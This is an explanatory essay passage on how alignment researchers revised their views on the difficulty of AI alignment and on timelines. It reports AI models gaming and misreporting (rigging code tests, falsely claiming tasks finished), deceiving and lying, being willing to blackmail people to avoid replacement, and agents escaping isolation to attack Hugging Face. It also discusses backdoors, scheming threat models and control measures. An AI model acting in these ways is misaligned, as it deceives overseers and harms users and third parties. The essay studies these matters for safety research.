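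That is a point about what models know, but Leike told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the main question was how to get them to care. He also had evidence about how models behave. When he began working on human feedback, he thought it more likely than not that his team could not make it work well in the time it had. By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with only about 50,000 human comparisons, and people preferred its answers to those of an untuned model 100 times larger. Leike reasoned that a failure would have made him think alignment was harder than he had expected, so the success should make him think it was easier.

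His hope also came from choosing a smaller goal. He did not know how to align a superintelligence, but he thought people might not have to. They could build an AI that was as good as they were at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that AI could work on the rest. This plan leaves less work for people but does not make a superintelligence any easier to align, so someone who adopts it may become more hopeful without having learned anything about how to align one.

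### Checking work and doing it

People would still have to check what the AI produced. Leike argued that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, citing NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike called this agreement incredibly high, but the conference rejects most papers, and two committees that each accepted a quarter of them at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

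The cost of checking determines how much time automation can save. Leike told Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, that he wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which could make researchers 100 or 1,000 times as productive. If all tasks take equally long, the rule is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share people still do + share automated × relative cost of checking)

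If 99% of the work is automated and nothing is checked, the work goes 100 times faster. If checking takes 1.2% as long as doing the work, as in the conference example, the speed-up falls to about 46 times. If checking takes half as long, it falls to about 2 times.

Leike acknowledged that some work is harder to check than to produce, especially if its maker wants to hide something. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. OpenAI had therefore measured whether models detect flaws that they do not report. Researchers trained a model to tell good answers from flawed ones, then asked a similar model to describe the flaws in writing. If the trained model recognised 90% of the flaws and the written criticisms mentioned 60%, the 30-point gap would represent flaws that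 models could detect but did not report. The measured gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew, which worried Leike.

He also warned against making too much of these results. Current AI was not smarter than people, so researchers were playing "on easy mode". Failing at this stage would be a bad sign, but succeeding would not guarantee success later.

### A four-year deadline

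Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined Leike's team, argued in a spring 2023 essay that alignment was solvable but that the field was not on track to solve it. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 people were on its team for aligning future systems. He thought many of the 300 were doing theory with little connection to real models, or refining methods that would predictably fail once AI was too capable for people to supervise.

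Aschenbrenner's two claims are compatible because being on track depends on how much work people are doing and how soon they must finish. He thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because a comparable effort would not have produced GPT-4 either. His argument makes the decade of disappointing research that Bengio described weaker evidence of intractability, but it doesn't establish that a larger effort would succeed. One reader replied that nobody had shown alignment to be solvable at all, and that believing it was solvable might encourage companies to go faster.

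In July 2023 OpenAI announced the kind of concentrated effort Aschenbrenner had wanted. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike would lead the new Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast scale.

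OpenAI set the mid-2027 deadline partly because it believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and a solution that came after superintelligence would be too late. But the deadline shouldn't be read as Leike's forecast for AGI. When Wiblin passed on a listener's question about whether Leike expected AGI in roughly four years, Leike did not say yes. He described the four-year figure as a compromise between not knowing how much time there was and wanting an ambitious target that the team could still meet.

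The plan is better evidence of how hard Leike thought alignment would be. Someone who expected alignment to take 40 years of human work would promise it in four only if they were counting on a great deal of help from AI. A company that thought existing methods were sufficient would not need a new team, and OpenAI wrote that human feedback would not scale to superintelligence because people could not reliably supervise it. Leike's position was closest to Anthropic's intermediate scenario, in which alignment is hard but solvable.

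Leike gave Filan a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align an automated researcher, by mid-2026 that researcher should be mostly finished, and the team would spend the last year using it. The schedule depended on AI progress. OpenAI had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it wasn't very useful. If models were still too weak in 2027, the project would take longer, but the danger would also be further away. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive in less than four years, the team would have to change its plan.

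The same progress leads both to AI that can help with alignment research and to AI that is too capable to supervise, so a delay to the second could delay the first as well. The time between the first AI of each kind therefore matters more than the date the second arrives. That time could be short, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably also help to build a stronger AI. Leike answered that alignment would gain more from automation because it is the smaller field. On Aschenbrenner's figures, adding 1,000 automated researchers to each side would multiply the alignment workforce by more than four and the wider field by 1.01. But this calculation assumes that companies divide the new labour equally. If they divided it in proportion to the existing workforces, both would grow by the same factor.

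### 85%, 15% and a range from 10% to 90%

Leike told Filan in July 2023 that he gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from probably 60% a year earlier. Few researchers have put numbers on a change in the prospects for alignment itself. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during that year, but the reasons he gave Filan were essentially the ones he had published in December, so it is unclear why his estimate rose.

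Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the project's chance of success at 15%. Leike pointed out that the market's figure covered success within four years, while his own 85% had no deadline. A person could believe both figures, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that Leike and the market's traders disagreed about how hard alignment was. Together, the figures would imply about an 18% chance (15 ÷ 85) that the plan, if it succeeds at all, does so by mid-2027.

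Leike told Wiblin that p(doom) was not a useful question and that his answer would depend more on his mood than on the world. Wiblin offered his own range of between 10% and 90%, and Leike said he would probably give the same one. Neither named a date. The range is consistent with the 85%, because a technical solution would not prevent misuse or guarantee that every company adopted it, and Leike had named misuse and failures of governance as separate problems. The range is too wide to show whether he had become more or less worried.

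### Leaving OpenAI

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had never fulfilled the 20% commitment.

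None of this shows that Leike had found alignment harder. He expressed urgency when he said people were long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI, but he gave no new date. He complained that the company put too little effort into the problem. A researcher who thinks a problem is solvable has, if anything, more reason to be angry when an employer neglects it. He could still have left with a higher estimate of the danger, because a plan with an 85% chance of success with a company's backing is less likely to succeed without it. He then joined Anthropic and kept working on automating alignment research.

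### The worry of early 2025

In January 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, adding in the subtitle that it increasingly looked solvable. He had been "pretty nervous" about a year earlier, when developers had begun to train models much more heavily by reinforcement learning. Some old arguments about misalignment concern this kind of training. According to them, a model trained this way will become more of an agent, seek control for the reason Hinton gave, and hide what it is doing.

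The behavior of some of the new models fitted the prediction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests meant to check its code. OpenAI's o1 deceived people at high rates in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. In experiments, most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed the most deception yet recorded, and Anthropic removed most of it before release. Leike described his fears in an internal memo, which he later said "didn't age well".

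Automated audits were the main reason Leike changed his mind. In an audit, researchers give an AI auditor a scenario to investigate, such as one in which the model under test faces imminent shutdown and can prevent it only by harming people. The auditor talks to that model and tries to make it misbehave. A third model reads the transcript and scores it.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude 4 models released that May. Opus 4.5 improved on it in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level. Leike was most impressed by how simple the fixes were. To stop behaviour like the blackmail, his colleagues made some example conversations, some training scenarios and some artificial data for the model that assigns rewards. That behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

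The audit results are better evidence about the difficulty of alignment than GPT-4's good answers to moral questions, because they show what a model does under pressure. Modest amounts of work reduced the problem Leike had feared. If heavy reinforcement learning had instead made models steadily more deceptive despite every attempt to correct them, he would have had strong grounds for pessimism.

An audit, though, measures behaviour only in the situations somebody thought to try, and only as well as the scoring model can detect misbehaviour. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Anthropic found that one dataset had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice, and removed that dataset. The finished model noticed less often and misbehaved less, so Leike judged that awareness of tests explained only a small part of the improvement. He could not vouch for other companies' models. Later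 experiments by Kutasov, who did most of the work on the blackmail problem, showed that a near-zero score on a familiar kind of scenario does not mean the remedy will work in other kinds.

Leike called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. He also said that simple remedies work in both directions, and that someone could easily make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

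### Still on easy mode

Three years after his first post, Leike wrote that researchers were still on easy mode because they could read and understand what the models produced. Nearly all their work depended on this, from writing training data to checking transcripts. Once models act in ways people cannot follow, improving them would be like raising the score on a test that nobody can read or fully trust. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it remained unsolved. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, put more weight on this point and argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the hard part was still ahead.

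Leike's group spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, but made little progress in supervising AI on the hard ones, and he didn't really know why. Many parts of alignment research are themselves fuzzy, because researchers often disagree about which ideas are good.

He was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, largely because he thought an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running most standard experiments and reading most transcripts. In the same post he warned that AI had begun to automate AI research in general, so capabilities might improve much faster and leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a similar assessment the same year.

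Leike gave no date, so his timeline can't be compared exactly with the one from 2023. He had already told Filan that a very rapid takeoff was reasonably likely. Some of the lost time had also passed in the interim, since the decade had seven and a half years left in July 2023 and five in January 2026. The evidence that automation had started was new. The remaining work looked more manageable to him, but he could no longer assume there would be enough time to do it.

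### Testing the automated researcher

Two experiments published after the January post support Leike on problems where progress is easy to measure. He helped to run one of them, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

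gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 79.4% recovers 97% of the gap. AI agents reached 97% on a set of chat data and beat a baseline that human researchers had tuned. Anthropic reports that nine agents working in parallel took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that price, a developer could buy a lot of alignment research quickly, provided that the results could be scored.

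*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader test. Agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks, without making the model less capable. They found improvements for all ten. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' methods and 68 with the human researchers' methods.

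The margin probably overstates the agents' advantage, because it compares their best ideas, refined through repeated testing, with the average human idea. But their methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This answers the simplest objection, that the agents had only learned to raise one score.

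Judging research ideas has proved much harder. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose between two AI safety proposals at a time and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. They kept the 92 pairs on which researchers felt strongly after discussing their disagreements. They estimated that one experienced researcher would match the others' choices on 77% of the pairs, or about 71. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched them on 60%, or about 55. Guessing would match 46 on average, and 55 or more about 4% of the time. One reader objected that the researchers and the models had spent very little time on each proposal, so both might do better with more.

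Leike's old principle was that evaluation is easier than production, but in these results the models are better at producing improvements than at judging proposals. The two tasks provide different feedback, however. An agent that reduces deception learns from every experiment whether its idea worked, while a model choosing between proposals has to predict which one experts will prefer without trying either. Leike had foreseen this difficulty, and in January he suggested that agents with poor taste could try many ideas, discard most of the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. He also thought that decisions of taste took up only a small part of researchers' time.

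The August results suggest that this can work where a benchmark can be used to separate good results from bad. It is less promising for the problem Leike calls hard, because nobody has a test they can trust for it. Leaving even a small share of decisions to people also limits the speed-up. If matters of taste take 5% of researchers' time and people keep handling them, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however fast everything else becomes.

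### When every checker makes the same mistake

A reader replied to Leike's January post that the main danger was models making the same mistakes, rather than the quality of a typical judgement. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most alignment research, they may all overlook the same flaw. People also cannot isolate and check only the doubtful parts, because the work involves small judgements throughout, such as which result to plot or which pattern to mention.

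Suppose five reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, the same as for one reviewer. If they share a blind spot that covers 10% of flaws and make only independent mistakes on the rest, the chance is still about 10%, some 300 times the independent figure. Having models repeat the most interesting experiments, as Leike suggests, would catch accidents and bugs but not an assumption that every copy shares.

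*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the argument to safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe. It warns that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Even if each piece of evidence is sound, developers would be far too confident if they counted ten results that rest on one assumption as ten independent confirmations. Human researchers share biases too, but AI agents can share the same weights, which makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

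Leike's best answer is that alignment researchers can still read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, since it works in their own field. This is most convincing when there is little work to review. A single automated run can leave hundreds of code changes for a person to check, and agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat. Developers could use models from several companies, although these learn from much the same text, or have people independently redo part of the research. Either precaution would take time, and Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a shortage of time is one of the main reasons to automate the research.

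## Researchers who found alignment harder, or no easier

Leike became more hopeful about alignment while the time left to solve it seemed to be shrinking. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus became more alarmed in 2023 without expecting AGI any sooner. In the week he signed the pause letter, he publicly endorsed Hinton's worry about extinction, and some readers wondered whether he had changed his mind about how close AGI was. He answered in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had not changed. He still thought large language models had little to do with AGI and called them an "off-ramp" on the road to it.

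What worried him was mediocre AI, by which he meant unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. He argued that the danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its power, which often comes down to access. Chatbots had caused little trouble as a lab curiosity. By 2023 criminals knew about them, and one start-up had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program. His argument amounts to a simple product:

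expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

If a chatbot does something seriously harmful once in a million conversations, 10,000 conversations in a lab will probably produce no harm, while a billion conversations will produce about 1,000 cases. Giving the chatbot access to people's bank accounts would make each case worse. Wider use and greater access therefore greatly increase the danger, even though the chatbot is no harder to align and AGI is no closer.

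Marcus wrote that "the real issue is control" and that future systems might be even harder to control than current ones. He didn't present this as a new opinion, and he didn't predict extinction. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted that he had not signed the one-sentence statement in May. In the same interview, which the Taipei Times (2023) also carried, he called the risks of poorly controlled AI "maybe not literally existential".

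Marcus's p(doom) did rise two years later, to "maybe 3%". In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he attributed this mainly to Elon Musk, who had enormous political influence, planned to build billions of robots and could not stop his company's chatbot, Grok, from producing antisemitic and violent text. Marcus inferred that the company handled alignment by trial and error. He also doubted that training data alone could ever align a system that cannot reason about moral principles, which is a judgement about how hard alignment is. But he still considered Grok "a long way from AGI", and most of the increase came from Musk's recklessness, which would fall under deployment and the human response in Carlsmith's chain of premises.

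His timeline may also have shortened somewhat, though his reasons for worry did not depend on when AGI would arrive. AGI Friday's *Boom XOR Bust* reports that he had gradually shifted to saying AGI was at least a decade away.

### Hubinger's reasons for expecting a harder stage

Evan Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He wrote that, if he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want on reflection over what a typical person would want.

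Hubinger compared possible levels of difficulty using a graph by his colleague Chris Olah. If developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, such as rigging tests or blackmail, alignment is about as hard as inventing the steam engine, and he expected them to manage it. But it could be as hard as the Apollo programme, and he thought researchers had seen little evidence against that.

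One reason, which Leike also gave, is that developers can reliably correct a model only while they can follow its work. Hubinger thought developers still could. Researchers already used AI to help them read transcripts, but only because the transcripts were so long.

His other reason concerns why a model behaves well. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three ways training could produce bad motives, and he revisited them in the essay.

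| How training could produce bad motives | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a model with harmful goals of its own | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful persona, a character the model has learned to play | 10–15% | Developers have met only versions that are easy to detect |
| Heavy reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces an agent with lasting goals | 20–25% | Still the greatest worry, and almost untested |

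Hubinger argued that the harmful personas seen so far resemble villains from fiction. A weak model can try to imitate a real superintelligence, but it does so badly, so training doesn't reward the attempt. A stronger model does it better, and training may start to favour that persona. If the persona is also hostile, it will probably hide its motives much better than a fictional villain does.

Hubinger explains how ordinary commercial training could produce a dangerous AI. Companies want AI that can run a business for months or years, and training a system to succeed at this rewards it for gathering money and influence. With enough of this training, the system may become an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. Such an agent has a reason to behave well during training, because developers might otherwise change its goals. Once it behaves well for that reason, training that scores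 only results can no longer correct its goals, as with Bensinger's imaginary AI that wants digits of pi.

### Whether developers can learn from their failures

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, replied that alignment was much easier than people had expected because developers can fail many times and recover, just as engineers learn from a bridge that falls and build the next one better. He did not think any single new model would suddenly become able to take over, since models are expensive to train and improve gradually. An aligned model could therefore supervise the training of a slightly smarter successor, which could supervise the next. Besides looking at results, developers could examine a model's internal activity and have other models read its reasoning.

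Hubinger agreed that this was the main plan and that it had a reasonable chance of working. He also agreed that one new model was unlikely to be able to take over the world directly. But he objected that it wouldn't need to, because developers will probably use each model to help design the next. A misaligned model could quietly align its successor to itself and leave any takeover to a later generation. Developers might not notice this failure, so they couldn't learn from it the way engineers learn from a collapsed bridge.

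To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 generations of models, each with a 5% chance of turning out misaligned. If developers notice and repair 95% of the failures, the chance that at least one goes unrepaired is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 5%. If they notice and repair only half, it is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, even though each generation is just as likely to be misaligned. The two men's underlying disagreement was about whether developers will still be able to detect failures in models smarter than themselves. Garriga-Alonso's comparison with bridges assumes they will.

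Hubinger also argued that AI progress is exponential, so the gap between a model and its supervisor will keep growing. Another participant objected that this depends on the unit. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles with each generation, from one hour to two, four and eight, the gap in hours grows from one to two to four, but each model is twice as good as the last by that measure. Ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen roughly in a straight line. Hubinger acknowledged that the measurement was tricky but thought the growth in task length and in revenue from AI was suggestive. Neither directly measures how well one model can supervise the next.

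### Whether Hubinger changed his mind

By his own figures, Hubinger had become slightly more optimistic. Treating the three dangers in the table as independent and taking the midpoint of each range gives a combined chance of catastrophe in early 2024 of 1 − 0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775, or about 37%. Lowering the first danger from 7.5% to 3% reduces this to about 34%. Hubinger did not combine his estimates this way, and the calculation leaves out failures of supervision, but it gives an idea of how little had changed. His essay gives no date for very capable AI, so it shows no change in his timeline.

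The essay therefore mostly explains why he had not changed his view. That can be reasonable because, as in the dispute over GPT-4, good behaviour is weak evidence to someone who expected it even if alignment is hard. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that today's models would have a 90% chance of behaving well if it is easy. If they think the models would have an 80% chance of behaving well even if it is hard, seeing good behaviour lowers their estimate that alignment is hard only from 50% to 47%. If they think that chance would be 30%, their estimate falls to 25%.

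Hubinger is close to the first case. In early 2023 he and his co-authors had already argued that learning to predict text would probably not produce an agent with its own goals, so he could take only modest comfort when it didn't. Garriga-Alonso thought the second case described many earlier pessimists, who had expected AI to surpass human intelligence almost at once and to pursue its goals ruthlessly. Someone with those expectations should have become more hopeful.

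Researchers could keep arguing that the hard part lies ahead no matter how much good news they got. Hubinger partly avoids this problem by proposing that researchers train models on long tasks that reward power-seeking and see whether the predicted agents appear, before companies produce them by accident.

Some researchers doubted that current models were well aligned. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes one of its researchers' experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts and then reported that they had finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheated without making it clear. A second copy of the model, asked to review the work, sometimes missed the cheating even when told exactly what kind to look for. The post suggests that training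 had rewarded work that looked good to a grader, and that models' apparent usefulness was improving faster than their actual usefulness.

Leike had counted Opus 4.5 among his reasons for optimism. His view is compatible with the Redwood researcher's, because his audits looked for dramatic misconduct under pressure, while the Redwood researcher gave models long, hard-to-check assignments and warned that most people use models differently. The Redwood findings are better evidence of where alignment is difficult than of whether it has become more difficult, and they involved no change of timeline.

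### Borretti's three changes of mind

In *The Education of a Doomer*, Fernando Borretti (2026), a programmer and blogger, described going from general optimism about AI to extreme concern. He explained his old and new views on economics, alignment and control separately.

He had assumed that people would always find work, or at least live comfortably on a state income, but he came to doubt that a state would keep paying people who had neither economic nor political power. He had also assumed that people would want to stay in charge. Now he expected them to hand over power to AI, partly because those who did so would outcompete those who didn't, and partly because they would come to believe that AI made better decisions. He based this on things he had seen, such as professors defending AI-written papers and people settling arguments with screenshots of ChatGPT. Both problems could arise even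 if every AI did exactly what its users intended, so they don't bear on how hard alignment is.

In his section on alignment, Borretti says he had hoped it would be a normal engineering problem. Early language models seemed very human, could discuss morality well and were too weak to do much damage. He thought this changed from about 2024, when reinforcement learning became the main way to improve models. In his view, it made their reasoning and even their prose harder to understand, and made them increasingly misaligned, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

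Borretti clearly reported that alignment had come to look harder, and he gave a cause. But the evidence is thin. He gave no measurements, and the worst behaviour that Leike had feared from the same kind of training fell sharply between the models of early and late 2025. Borretti also wrote that capabilities were growing far faster than people's ability to control or understand AI. That could become true because companies sped up, even if alignment were no harder than before. He reported no change in when he expected AGI.

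### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

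*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how the attack changed its writer's views on both alignment and timelines. The writer worked for an AI safety organisation and had put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, based mostly on feeling. After the attack, the writer thought it very unlikely that companies had aligned their models in any deep way, and attributed the good behaviour users saw to fragile outer guardrails. The writer had previously given much less weight to timelines of six months to two years, but now thought there might be "far less time than I used to think".

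The post treats these two changes separately and gives an unusual reason why the date matters. The writer had trusted politicians and the public to respond to a serious warning within 5 to 10 years. With less time, good laws could arrive too late, regardless of progress in alignment research. The writer now considered a serious loss of control the default outcome, but thought society would probably avoid it. Some of the alarm had little to do with new information. The writer no longer felt emotionally distant from a danger already accepted in theory, much like Carlsmith after encountering the newest language models.

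Another person who changed their mind that summer wrote in *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) that the companies "don't seem to know how to train aligned AIs", but described this as a failing of institutional culture. A careless company can fail at a task that is not especially hard.

### Why the attack is ambiguous evidence

Models had been cheating on tests for years, but an agent breaks into a computer system only if it both tries to and is skilled enough to succeed. If 1% of 10,000 agents attempt a break-in, 100 try. If none of those attempts succeed with an old generation of models and 10% succeed with a new one, break-ins rise from zero to about ten, although the new models are no more willing to misbehave. The attack alone therefore can't show whether models had become worse behaved or only more capable. Observers surprised by the agents' skill had reason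 to shorten their timelines, while those surprised by the agents' willingness to attack had reason to think worse of current alignment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides better evidence about willingness. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had reinforced elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had, in effect, rewarded cheating and then given very persistent agents problems that some of them could not solve honestly.

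This explains the attack without assuming that careful alignment training would have failed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research went further and suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training at all, in which case the attack could not show that such training doesn't work. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* called this a useful reminder but noted that it was only a guess. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also saw a systems problem more than an alignment problem. Zvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, thought that better safeguards would not be enough as models improved and that developers had to fix training itself. "We do not know how to do that," he wrote. Of these readings, Zvi's is the most directly about how hard alignment is, but one failure by a company that had rewarded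 the wrong thing is weak evidence for it.

OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This is encouraging because the measures already existed. But the Forum writer was concerned about the model's aims, and the result doesn't show that those had changed. If one agent in ten would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 attackers among 20,000 agents, and any of them might share what it finds.

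Scott Alexander saw little reason for either update. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he called the attack a textbook case of misalignment but wrote that "none of this is conceptually new or surprising". Anyone who had expected training for success to produce such behaviour had no reason to change their estimate. He also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen's calmer view, comparing it to taking comfort from the light rain at the edge of a hurricane.

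Others looked mainly at what agents would soon be able to do. One, quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, predicts that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The same writer "continue[s] to expect" very rapid progress, so this forecast may not reflect a change in timeline.

### Evidence that would point to a harder problem

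To show that alignment is harder than people had thought, researchers would need to separate it from capability. They could take a model with a known fault, try seriously to remove it, and record how much work that took. A few sets of examples were enough to stop Claude's blackmail. If the same fault took ten times as much work to remove from the next generation of models, and ten times more again from the one after, that would be strong evidence that alignment was getting harder, regardless of how timelines changed.

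Researchers can also create misaligned models on purpose. They call these model organisms, after the fruit flies and other species that biologists study. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that such experiments can show how easily misalignment arises and how well the remedies work. Hubinger's test of long tasks is one such experiment. His case would be much stronger if ordinary training on long tasks regularly produced agents that sought power and pretended to be aligned, and if the best available methods failed to prevent it. If researchers tried hard to produce such agents and couldn't, he would have reason to lower his largest estimate.

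An AI's behaviour alone provides only limited evidence of its aims. *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* points out that a scheming AI, one that hides its aims in order to gain power later, would actively interfere with attempts to learn what it wants. In *How will we update about scheming*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a chance of about 25% that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, and asked how far evidence gathered beforehand would reduce that uncertainty.

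Looking inside the model could help. Alexander describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words showed that Mythos was considering how to hide what it had done. One such case shows that a model can knowingly break a rule, but it would be worse news for alignment if training repeatedly removed the visible misbehaviour and left the hidden reasoning in place.

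The Redwood post includes a forecast that readers can check in April 2027. Its author gave a 70% chance that the faults the post describes would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. But the author thought similar faults would very likely persist in work so hard to check that experts often disagree about it. Companies have less commercial reason to fix those faults, so their persistence would be good evidence that alignment is hard only if developers had tried seriously to remove them.

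## David Dalrymple: less time and a much lower extinction estimate

In January 2026 David Dalrymple ran the AI safety programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious science. The Guardian's *World 'May Not Have Time' to Prepare for AI Safety Risks* (2026) reported his warning that rapid advances could outpace efforts to control powerful systems. The same month, in an apparent contradiction, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress, according to Transformer.

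Dalrymple probably held both views when he spoke to the Guardian, rather than changing his mind between the two statements. The Guardian published its article on 4 January, so he gave the interview no later than that. Transformer dates the lower estimate only to January, so it could have come a few days before the article or several weeks after. But he had been moving towards both views for some time. On 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that his programme was changing course because frontier AI had progressed faster than expected. In a dialogue with Alfour from early 2026, Dalrymple, who uses the name davidad online, said his belief that AI could learn what is good had returned over the past year.

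His estimates of the danger had been falling for several years.

| When | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2022 | In the 70s | p(doom), with no date |
| Until January 2026 | 40–50% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| January 2026 | 5–8% | The same, assuming no further progress on alignment |
| Mid-2026 | Less than 5% | p(doom), including misuse, war and economic competition |

He gave the first and last figures to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*.

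Dalrymple's January figure assumes that researchers make no more progress on alignment. In that case, it hardly matters to alignment whether superintelligence arrives in two years or in twenty, so his shorter timeline and lower extinction estimate are mostly compatible. He was in effect saying that existing methods would probably be enough, which is Anthropic's optimistic scenario.

It is less clear whether the earlier 40–50% estimate rested on the same assumption. If it allowed for future progress, his view of alignment improved by more than the difference between the two estimates. His reasons also may not fully explain the fall. He dates his change of mind about language models to 2025, so if his estimate had already fallen from the 70s to 40–50% by then, something else caused that drop.

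### A method that was on schedule but too late

Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, aimed to use AI safely without making the AI itself trustworthy. He compared dangerous AI to uranium, which engineers can use if they build the right vessel around it. The AI would work inside a sealed system and produce, for example, a piece of software and a mathematical proof that the software met a specification. People would check the proof and take out only the software. The specification would contain enough tiebreakers, perhaps 50, that only one answer could satisfy it, so that the AI could not hide anything in its work. He estimated that tasks people could specify this tightly generate 5 to 12% of economic output.

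In 2022 he predicted that the research would take 5 to 10 years, which many people thought absurdly short. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the theory was still on schedule and that useful tools should exist by the end of 2027. But the time available had shrunk, and he said the method would have needed to be ready already to protect the world from an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

The plan had also required every country and company with enough computing power to use AI in this way. Dalrymple no longer thought they would all agree, partly because Reuters had reported a Chinese crash programme to end the country's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He now wanted to give the tools to well-aligned AI systems, which could use them to write secure software and defend against poorly aligned ones. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely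 first applications. His original plan had failed for lack of time, but he had become much more hopeful about the new one.

### Why he thought models had learned what is good

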